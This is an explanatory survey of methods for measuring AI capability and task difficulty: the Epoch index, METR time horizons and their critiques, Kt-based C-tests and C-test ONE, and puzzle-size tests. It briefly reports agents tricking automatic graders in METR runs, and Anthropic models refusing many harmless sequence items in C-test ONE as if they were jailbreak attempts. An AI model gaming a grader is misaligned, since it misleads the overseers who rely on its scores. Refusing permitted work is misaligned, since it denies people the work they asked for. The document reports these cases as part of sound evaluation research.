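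An evaluator can limit these shifts by calibrating with systems from several developers and keeping some older ones in each new sample, but the values will still change. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's index value can change when new data arrive, even if its own scores stay the same.

The units have no meaning outside the sample either. The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and any other two numbers would fit the data equally well. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which puts it 24 points above GPT-5, slightly more than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A developer can use these scores to see which model is better, but an employer can't use them to find out what work Claude Fable 5.2 can do.

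Epoch AI compared its capability estimates with METR's time horizons to make the estimates easier to interpret. The estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Epoch AI reported that, when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. This conversion expresses capability in hours of skilled human work, so it again requires human data, which calibration with AI systems had made unnecessary.

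## Is human working time a good scale of difficulty for agents?

METR measures a task's difficulty by the hours skilled people need to complete it, while other evaluators estimate a difficulty b from agents' results. An hour means the same thing in every benchmark, and employers already plan work in hours. But human time is a good scale of difficulty for agents only if a task's difficulty for agents rises steadily with the time people need.

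### From human times to a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR then runs each agent about six times on every task. A program scores each run as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the program.

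A long task has to be one coherent piece of work, such as debugging a system where each fix exposes a new fault. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

For each agent, METR fits this formula to the results, where t is a task's human time in minutes and P is the agent's chance of success:

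log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β × log2(t)

Every doubling of the human time lowers the log odds by β. The log odds are zero when P is one half, so the 50% time horizon is the time at which log2(t) = α/β. This gives an agent characteristic curve with human time on the horizontal axis. Its slope is a property of the agent, not of the item as in the two-parameter model.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon of any model METR had measured by March 2026. METR (2026) puts its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes in a research note from that month, and the note's other figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. These values correspond to α = 3.91 and β = 0.412, which give the following predictions.

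| Human time | log2 of minutes | Log odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 | 3.91 | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 3.91 | 2.30 | 91% |
| 1 hour | 5.91 | 1.48 | 81% |
| 4 hours | 7.91 | 0.65 | 66% |
| 12 hours | 9.49 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 24 hours | 10.49 | −0.41 | 40% |

Doubling the time a task takes a person divides Claude Opus 4.6's odds of success by only about 1.5, so the model should still solve two in five of the tasks that take a person 24 hours.

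METR fits each agent's curve separately, so adding a new agent does not change the horizons of older ones, whereas in the Epoch index it can. Changing the tasks does change METR's horizons. Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, progress since 2023 looked faster, with horizons doubling every 131 days instead of every 165.

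### How METR sets a task's time

When several people finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task's time is √(1 × 4), or two hours. The ordinary average would be two and a half hours. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) says ordinary averages would make times about 25% longer overall.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of METR's 228 tasks, or about 66, have no usable timing because nobody attempted them or too few people succeeded. For these tasks, METR relies on an expert's estimate. Estimates are most common among the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Timing tasks of that length is expensive, since having two people attempt each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours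 of skilled work.

METR estimates that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A task that an expert estimates at eight hours could easily take two hours or 32. Such errors tend to lengthen the measured time horizons of the strongest agents. Many of the tasks with the longest listed times are overestimated, just as many of the top scorers on an exam were lucky, so an agent that solves them gets credit for longer work than it did.

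METR discards failed human attempts, which shortens its listed times. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task takes them longer than that, but the average leaves this out. METR explains that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. For some comparisons, though, the listed times are too long. The people METR hires are new to each task, and an employee who knows the code, or a top engineer, would be quicker.

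*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how much these problems affect time horizons. Counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Allowing for random error in the human times widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If all the times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every listed time were twice the true one, every agent's horizon would also be doubled, and the rate of growth would stay the same.

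An error that grows with task length would change the measured rate of progress. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If so, their speed would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and recent agents' horizons would be understated relative to those of older agents. METR acknowledges a similar risk. Most of its longest tasks have only estimated times, so a consistent error in those estimates could distort how much progress seemed to speed up in 2025.

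### Too few long tasks

The estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and adds that it is hard to tell agents apart at this level. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because Time Horizon 1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours, and so lacks the 60-hour tasks on which failures would rule out a horizon of 66 hours.

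With so few long tasks, details of the analysis matter more. METR recalculated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in several ways.

| Calculation | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit | 12.0 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Corrected for errors in human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only, and corrected for errors | 5.3 hours |

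In the second row, better results shorten the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 failed a few very easy tasks, and a curve with only two parameters can fit these failures only by being shallow, which moves its 50% point to longer tasks. When METR counted all the short tasks as solved, the curve became steeper, so the 50% horizon shrank by a quarter while the 80% horizon nearly doubled.

The drop in the third row comes almost entirely from five public tasks in AI research, on which Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. METR considers the scores legitimate and thinks the result shows how much a few tasks can matter.

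To make the correction in the last two rows, METR added random errors to the human times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated the trend back to zero error. The result is rough because adding errors as large as those already present sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. METR notes that most reasonable alternatives shorten the 50% horizons of recent models but leave them within the published intervals.

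By May 2026 METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report rapid progress in the skills that AI research requires, and add that these skills are becoming harder to measure. METR's update of 20 November uses new, harder tasks, which it still grades by human time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimates that some of these would take people far longer than the original tasks. The new tasks therefore allow METR to measure longer horizons, but errors in estimated human times still matter at those lengths.

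The update also includes open-ended work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long horizon on tasks with checkable answers therefore does not extend to work that depends on this kind of judgement.

### Does each doubling add the same difficulty?

METR's formula assumes that an increase in human working time from 2 to 4 minutes makes a task as much harder for an agent as an increase from 2 to 4 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this with METR's results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They replaced log2(t) with a flexible curve that never falls as time increases but can be steep in some places and flat in others. The same curve converts human time into difficulty for all 26 systems.

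The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks in the flat stretch differ in difficulty, but their human times are of little use for predicting which are harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average difficulty rises by 0.3 units between 3 and 30 minutes and by 2 units between 30 minutes and 5 hours. An agent would then need almost seven times as large a gain in ability to move its horizon from 30 minutes to 5 hours as from 3 to 30 minutes, but METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump.

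To check that the flat stretch was real, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their models to four fifths of the task families (groups of similar tasks) and predicted results on the rest. Their models beat METR's straight line on all 12 measures of prediction quality. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which mainly date from the time of GPT-4. Some of these systems' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems.

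The finding therefore affects our view of past progress more than our view of the present. By METR's figures, horizons grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Much of that fifteenfold increase lies in the flat stretch, so ability probably grew less than it appears to on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability as the Rasch model does, without converting it into time. After they rescaled these abilities to fit METR's chart, the abilities explained 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, a closer match than their own time horizons achieved. METR's straight line uses results on tasks of every length, so a flat stretch in one part of the range has little effect on each system's horizon. METR's chart can therefore be read as a chart of Rasch ability,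 with hours as approximate labels that are least reliable between 2 and 30 minutes.

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to AI systems' results on METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks, then compared the estimated difficulty of METR's tasks with their human times. Difficulty explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. If a task with difficulty b = 0 takes 20 minutes, one with b = 3 should take 20 × 2.26³ minutes, or nearly four hours.

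Liu and colleagues use this conversion to predict human times for tasks that nobody has timed people on. They report that the predictions agree well with rough human estimates for SWE-bench Verified, and they find that the length of task the best models can solve has doubled about every six months. The conversion is based on METR's human times, so any errors in those times carry over to it. The 81% is also easier to reach because METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours. Time can predict difficulty well across that whole range but still predict it poorly among tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes.

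Estimating human working time from agents' failures is riskier when tasks are hard for agents for reasons unrelated to length. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, for example, the agent has to close an advertisement that drifts across the screen. A person can do this in moments, but the estimate would be much longer.

Tasks longer than 30 hours raise the same issue as those in the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty must keep rising at the same rate beyond the range they studied. If it levels off there, horizons could rise sharply after a modest gain in ability. If it rises more steeply, horizons could stall while agents keep improving.

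### What happens at 50%

A 50% horizon of two hours might mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task, or that it always solves half of them and never the rest. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes its estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 solved about a third of the tasks every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an independent even chance, six runs on the same task would all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time.

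In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI system's repeated runs on a task all had the same result in 83% of cases. If METR's curve gave the right chance of success on each task and runs were independent, the share would be about 60%. Repeated attempts at one task therefore violate the independence that IRT models assume. Ten more runs on the same task add much less information than one run on each of ten new tasks.

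The excess agreement also means that tasks of equal length differ a good deal in difficulty for agents. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR overlooks this variation and so overstates 80% horizons roughly tenfold. That claim seems too strong, because METR fits its curve to the results on all tasks, easy and hard, so the variation already affects the curve. METR also tried a method that tracks the success rate across task lengths without assuming a particular curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, this method gives an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 7 minutes, close to the standard method's 1 hour 10 minutes. Moss adds that the correction would shift forecasts of AI progress by no more than about a year, because it lowers the whole trend without changing its slope.

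*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* questions the 50% threshold because people fail long tasks too, so an agent that succeeds half the time may already be more reliable than they are. It instead looks for the longest tasks on which an agent succeeds more often than METR's human testers. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. This calculation relies on data from failed human attempts, which METR considers unreliable. If people abandoned long tasks out of boredom, for example, agents would seem to overtake them too early.

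### Does the risk of failure fall as a task goes on?

Some researchers have used the shape of the curve to infer what happens during a task. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. The agent would then have a half-life. If that were one hour, it would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

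Actual curves are often shallower than a constant hazard predicts. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, so a constant hazard would give it an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, over three times what METR found. Later analyses fitted curves in which the hazard can change, and Ord concluded in 2026 that an agent's risk of failure probably declines as it works through a task.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve cannot support this conclusion. If agents had a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks, whatever their length, and 10 hours on the other half, the hazard would be constant within every task.

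| Human time | Treacherous tasks solved | Straightforward tasks solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 99% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 2% | 93% | 47% |
| 2 hours | 0% | 87% | 44% |

The overall success rate drops steeply at first and then levels off, even though the risk of failure within each task does not fall. The agent already fails nearly all the treacherous tasks at one hour, so making tasks longer adds failures only on some of the straightforward ones.

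According to Zhao, if the 80% horizon on a METR curve is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or even rises within each task. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

Repeated runs supply some of the missing information by showing how much tasks of the same length differ. Even then, an analyst has to assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption in four experiments with two openly available models, using an artificial task in which a program could check every step. When Zhao asked for twice as many steps, the models made more mistakes on the early steps that both versions shared. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of data that the longer versions required. A long task can therefore be harder from the start,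 perhaps only because the agent has more material to track.

A time horizon can still summarize success on tasks of different lengths. But METR's results record only whether each run ultimately succeeded, so they cannot show whether an agent that has worked without error for nine hours is likely to finish the tenth.

### Where time predicts success poorly

Time horizons vary greatly between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on computer tasks that depend on vision. At those ratios, an agent with a 12-hour software horizon would have a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes on visual computer tasks. METR gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

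Time can still be a good scale when agents' horizon is short. If agents' success on visual tasks falls steadily as the tasks get longer, time still ranks those tasks correctly, and the evaluator only needs a separate horizon for them. The scale fails when success barely depends on time. Nguyen and Fithian cite two such cases: METR's study of questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues of tasks from a wide range of occupations. METR reports another case, from software. SWE-Lancer consists of freelance programming jobs with known prices, which should roughly reflect the hours each job takes. But OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, and the METR researcher who reported this did not know why.

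Critics also doubt that METR's software tasks resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, Nathan Witkin rejects the defence that other benchmarks show the same trend, arguing that many of their human times are guesses, that their tasks are similarly unrealistic, and that AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. The benchmarks could therefore agree because they share errors.

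METR concedes that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests do. It also accepts that companies can train models on any kind of task that a program can grade, so such tasks are likely to overstate performance in real work. METR argues that horizons on one kind of task still show how fast agents are improving at it, as long as nobody reads them as the length of job an agent can take over.

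An evaluator can check whether human time is a good scale of difficulty for a new kind of task before publishing horizons for it. Nguyen and Fithian recommend estimating each task's difficulty from AI systems' results and plotting it against human time. If difficulty rises steeply compared with the scatter around the curve, time is a good scale for those tasks. If the curve is flat and the scatter wide, difficulty may be hard to predict from anything, or some other property may predict it better. They suggest that human time may not be the best scale for robotics tasks.

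## Can difficulty be defined from the task alone?

Agents' results and human working times are available only after someone has attempted the task, and human ratings depend on the rater. Researchers have therefore tried to compute difficulty from the task itself. Most of this work uses algorithmic information theory, which measures something's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

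### The cost of finding a pattern

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A text that repeats "ab" a million times has a low K, because a short loop can print it. A million random letters almost certainly have a high K, because no program that prints them will be much shorter than the letters. K is a natural first measure of difficulty for puzzles that consist of finding a pattern. But no general procedure can compute K, and K doesn't account for how long the program takes to run.

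The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a variant, Kt, that adds the logarithm of the running time:

Kt = the smallest value of (program length in bits + log2 of running time) among all programs that produce the answer

The formula reflects how much work a search takes. A solver that can recognise the right answer but does not know how to produce it can try all programs in parallel, halving a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. This method, called universal search, takes about 2^l × t steps in total to finish running a program of length l that needs t steps. The base-2 logarithm of that total is l + log2(t), so each extra unit of Kt doubles the work.

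A toy machine shows how this grades letter series. The machine has eight instructions, so each takes three bits. It starts at the letter a, and its instructions include printing the current letter, moving forward or back one letter, and repeating the program from the start.

| Series | Program | Length | Steps to print 8 letters | Kt | Search steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h | print, next, repeat | 9 bits | 24 | 13.6 | 12,288 |
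| a, a, b, b, c, c, d, d | print, print, next, repeat | 12 bits | 16 | 16.0 | 65,536 |
| a, c, b, d, c, e, d, f | print, next, next, print, back, repeat | 18 bits | 24 | 22.6 | 6,291,456 |

The third series takes 512 times as much searching as the first. The values depend on the machine, because a machine with an instruction for printing a letter twice would need a shorter program for the second series.

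### The C-test

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Kt to build the C-test in 1998. Each item is a series of letters that the test taker has to continue, as in many IQ tests. They generated the series with programs for a very simple computer and graded each series by searching through all short programs.

They also required each series to have only one reasonable continuation. *Artificiality's First Exam*, a 2026 paper discussed below, explains this requirement with a series that fails it, a, b, b, c, c. If the first letter appears once, the second twice and the third three times, the next letter is c. If a appears once and every later letter twice, the next letter is d. Both rules are about equally simple. Showing a sixth letter, c, would rule out the second.

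When people took the C-test, they solved fewer items as Kt rose, and their results correlated with their scores on an IQ test. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) calls these results preliminary. The test had about eight difficulty levels, and the easiest and hardest did little to distinguish stronger test-takers from weaker ones.

The score was a weighted sum over the levels:

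score = sum over levels h of (h^e × share of items solved at level h)

With e = 0 every level counts equally, and with e = 1 an item at level 8 counts eight times as much as one at level 1. The test maker has to state how much hard items count, whereas in a plain average this depends on the mix of items.

Grading items this way takes a lot of computation. Finding the complexity of a program with 15 symbols meant running more than two trillion programs. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), a survey by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, reports another criticism, that the C-test is static. A letter series doesn't react to the test taker the way an agent's surroundings do.

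### From letter series to environments

Legg and Hutter proposed a measure for interactive tasks in 2007. Their universal intelligence adds up an agent's expected reward in every environment that a computer could simulate, with a weight for each:

universal intelligence = sum over environments of (2^−K × expected reward)

Here K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, as much as 1,024 environments of 20 bits combined. Complex environments outnumber simple ones, but not by enough to make up for this. Hernández-Orallo objects that a tester would normally want hard tasks to count at least as much as easy ones.

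The weights also depend on the programming language. For any two languages, the values of K differ by at most a fixed number of bits. This difference hardly matters for a program of a million bits, but it can completely change which environments are among the simplest, and the simplest environments have most of the weight. According to Hernández-Orallo, a suitable choice of language could turn the formula into almost any measure of performance.

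Nobody can test an agent in every possible environment, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed an "anytime" test in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010). The test adjusts the complexity of the environments and the time allowed based on the agent's results so far. It is meant to suit people, animals and machines of any ability and speed. The examiner can stop at any moment and get an estimate of the agent's intelligence, though longer tests give better estimates.

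The anytime test grades environments with a version of Kt. Its designers recognised that this measure is flawed, because some very complex environments are easy. With the endless patternless string, for example, an agent does well by the simple policy of copying it. Later tests graded environments by the complexity of the rules that generate them, but Hernández-Orallo judged the results unsatisfactory.

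The proposal from 2013 described in the first section avoids this problem by grading the policy instead of the environment. A letter series has no such gap, because the rule that generates it is also the rule the solver must find. Hernández-Orallo's 2014 note turns the proposal into a definition:

difficulty = length of the shortest policy whose expected result is at least 1 − ε

Results run from 0 to 1, and the tester accepts any result within ε of 1. An agent whose program is 80 bits long must fail every task with a difficulty above 80 bits, because if it succeeded, the difficulty would be 80 bits or less. Every agent characteristic curve therefore falls to zero at some point, so the tester can add up an agent's success rates over all difficulties without needing weights to keep the total finite.

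A definition based on program length alone classifies some hard tasks as easy. The rules of chess are short, so a program that plays perfectly by examining every possible continuation is also short, but no computer could finish running it. Adding the logarithm of the running time to the length corrects this; examining 10^40 positions would add about 133 bits. But a short program that runs for a very long time can then solve tasks of very high difficulty, so success rates need not fall to zero as difficulty rises unless the tester sets a time limit.

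*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) defines difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to find an acceptable policy by search, including the steps spent trying and checking other policies. This definition applies to a kind of task with many instances, such as addition, rather than to a single sum. Any single sum, not just one like 30 + 0, is easy for a program that prints the stored answer. A fixed benchmark task is likewise easy for an agent that has memorised the solution.

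### C-test ONE

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) introduces C-test ONE, a version of the C-test that replaces the simple computer with a language model. A program is a description in ordinary English, such as "the chemical elements", and the language model runs it by writing out the sequence. The language model used to measure difficulty is called the reference machine.

The length of a description depends on how likely the reference machine considers it after seeing the start of the sequence. If its probability is 1/1,024, it costs 10 bits. The running time is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the reference machine writes while working out the continuation. An item's difficulty is therefore:

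difficulty = the smallest value of (−log2 of the description's probability + log2 of tokens used) among the descriptions that work

Common knowledge adds little to a task's difficulty on this scale. On the original C-test's simple computer, however, a program that used the names of the months would have had to spell them out.

An item has to pass three checks:

1. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash writes a rule on a theme such as snooker, with a set number of facts to recall and operations to perform. In new sessions, it must produce the same sequence from the rule alone.
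2. Gemini then looks for shorter wordings of the rule, and for rival rules that fit the terms shown but continue differently. The item passes if every rival costs clearly more than the cheapest wording of the true rule. If a rival is too cheap, the test shows more terms.
3. The reference machine sees the start of the sequence, together with a hint, the full rule or nothing at all, and has to continue it correctly. The cheapest description that works gives the item its difficulty.

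Gemini wrote 151 items, and 107 passed the first check. With Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference machine, 71 of the 107 passed the second check and 51 passed the third. Hernández-Orallo calls these 51 certified. He estimates that producing 100 items that pass the first check costs about $140 in Gemini calls, plus computing time for the reference machine.

One certified item begins yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5. The rule is to reverse the name of each month, keep the first three letters and add the term's number, so the next term is enu6. Without a hint, Qwen3-14B could not continue the sequence. With the hint "nth month" it got four of the next 20 terms right, and with "Month names reversed" it got all 20. The second hint contributed 39.5 bits and the 1,792 tokens of working added 10.8, giving a difficulty of 50.3 bits. The real value may be slightly lower, because the pipeline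 never tried the shorter hint "Months reversed".

Twelve other language models, from Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, then tried to give the next five terms of each sequence. Each model had three attempts per sequence, and an attempt counted as correct only if all five terms were right.

| Difficulty in bits | Items | Average success, all 12 models | Average success, 6 strongest |
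|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to −0.67. Hernández-Orallo also fitted an agent characteristic curve to each model's results and defined the model's ability as the difficulty at which the curve crosses one half. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, has an ability of 143 bits. Ten of the models also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and their abilities on the two scales had a rank correlation of 0.76.

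The hardest certified item has a difficulty of 380 bits. Another item, at 303 bits, begins red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71. The colours are those of snooker balls in order of points value, and each number is the result of six steps of arithmetic. The twelve models failed all 36 attempts. Nearly all of them continued the colours correctly but got the numbers wrong. Qwen3-14B is much weaker than the best of these models, but it continued the sequence correctly when given the full rule. A weak model can therefore help grade items that stronger models fail, which matters for testing future systems.

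### How far to trust the bits

The evidence is thinnest for the hardest items. Only ten exceed 190 bits, and neither of the two other reference machines that Hernández-Orallo tried could certify any of them. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten on most of its attempts, so its true success rate on such items could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. The difficulty assigned to those two items was probably too high, because the working descriptions that set it spelled out lists that strong models have learned, such as the days of the week and the colours of the rainbow. The six strongest models succeeded on 61% of their attempts at one item and 78% at the other.

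Much simpler measures predict success almost as well as Kt. The number of characters in the lowest-Kt wording of the rule has a rank correlation of −0.70 with success. Leaving the running time out of Kt changes its correlation only from −0.79 to −0.78, because even the longest runs allowed add less than 14 bits. Kt has a clearer advantage among the harder half of the items, where its correlation with the six strongest models' success is −0.48, compared with −0.31 for the length of the rule. That correlation is still modest and rests on about 25 items.

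An individual item's measured difficulty depends heavily on the reference machine. The item with the reversed months has a difficulty of 50 bits with Qwen3-14B, 114 with the smaller Qwen3-8B and 128 with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. For the last two, only the full rule worked. The correlation between difficulty and success also falls to −0.53 with Qwen3-8B and −0.72 with Phi-4-reasoning, although each certified a different set of items. But the ranking of the twelve models hardly changes, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between the reference machines. The bits are therefore more reliable for comparing models than for grading a single item.

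Some failures had nothing to do with difficulty. Several Anthropic models refused many items, perhaps because the strange sequences looked like attempts to get around their safety rules. Hernández-Orallo let other models answer in their place, so about two fifths of the answers credited to Claude Fable 5.1 came from another model. Refusals and answers cut off by the token limit counted as failures. Treating these answers as missing instead left the overall correlation at −0.79 for the models that used substitutes.

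An item with a low Kt can also be hard. Suppose each term is the first byte of a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any input into a random-looking number. The rule fits on one line and runs quickly, so its Kt is low, but the terms reveal almost nothing about it. Such items cannot appear in C-test ONE, because a language model without a calculator cannot compute the hash needed to certify them. They might be included if the reference machine could run code.

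For tests of general agents, the main limitation is that C-test ONE contains only sequences, so it measures how hard it is to find a hidden rule. Someone filing an expense claim usually knows the rules, and the work is finding the receipts, following each step and noticing mistakes. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as the next kind of item, graded by the complexity of their solutions. Until someone tries this, the results are little evidence of whether Kt can grade an agent's ordinary work.

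### Puzzles that grow

A test maker can avoid estimating program lengths by using a puzzle that comes in different sizes. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. The test maker can produce as many levels as needed, and a program can check every move.

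In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple used this puzzle and three others to test models that write out their reasoning before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. On each puzzle, success fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. The team concluded that the models' reasoning has a basic limit.

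Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists the model Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen pointed out that the models' answers sometimes included a note that the list of moves was being cut short to save space. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, the models did well. Lawsen also found that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these, several actors, each with their own agent, must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. This is impossible with six or more actor-agent pairs and a boat that holds three people. Lawsen later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but the point about unsolvable puzzles is correct.

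The table shows how length alone could affect the Tower of Hanoi results. It assumes that writing a move takes ten tokens and that a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

The Apple team allowed up to 64,000 tokens, so a full list of moves for 13 disks would not have fit. But the token limit cannot be the whole explanation, because the models were already failing at about ten disks, where the list takes only a sixth of that allowance. The last column shows that success can collapse suddenly without a sudden change in ability. A small, constant risk of error on each move is enough to make success rare once the list is long.

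*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated two of the original experiments. It let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of long answers, but they still struggled at around eight disks. Given only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. The original collapse thus came partly from real errors in the Tower of Hanoi and partly from impossible items in the river crossing.

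Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without error (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). Their harness gave the model the method, prompted the model for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among several answers. The size at which a model fails therefore also depends on the harness.

Kt helps explain what the size of a puzzle measures. The same short program solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, and each extra disk doubles its running time, which adds only about one bit to Kt. Finding the method is therefore hardly more difficult for 15 disks than for five, but carrying it out by hand takes about 1,000 times as many moves. Lawsen asked for a program, which tested whether models could produce the method, while the Apple team also tested whether they could carry it out without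 a mistake.

Size is also a poor guide for comparing different puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river crossing with three pairs and a boat for two, which takes only 11. Even within the river crossing, a larger version can be easier. If the boat holds four people, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this takes 100 pairs across in 197 trips and needs no planning. With three pairs and a boat for two, the solver has to plan ahead and at one point bring back people who have already crossed.

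A test maker who grades items by size should therefore vary only the size. They should also check that each item has a solution and that a full answer fits within the agent's token limit. Results from several agents can then show whether success falls steadily as the puzzle grows.

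## Is one difficulty scale enough for a general agent?

Human ratings, agents' results, working time and program length each place a task on a single scale from easy to hard. A single scale is enough only if agents that are better at one kind of task are usually better at other kinds too. This tends to be true of people, which is why a single intelligence test score is informative.

### The general factor in people

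In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. He proposed that a single variable, the general factor or g, influences performance on all the tests. Analysts often estimate its strength with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the share captured at 40 to 60% for typical sets of human tests.

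If every pair among k tests has the same correlation r, the share is:

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

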